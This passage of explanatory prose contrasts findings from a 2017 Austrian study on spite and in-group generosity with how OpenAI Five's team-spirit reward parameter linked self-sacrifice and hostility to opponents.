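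People also differ from one another in ways that OpenAI Five's heroes did not. Boehm, Fleiss and Rybnicek (2017) used real money to measure the preferences of a representative sample of Austrians before and after the bitter 2016 presidential election. Those who were more spiteful towards the other side identified more strongly with their own group but tended to be less generous to its members. This fits poorly with the idea that self-sacrifice for one's group and hostility to outsiders go together. They did go together in OpenAI's formula, since raising team spirit gave every hero more reason for both.
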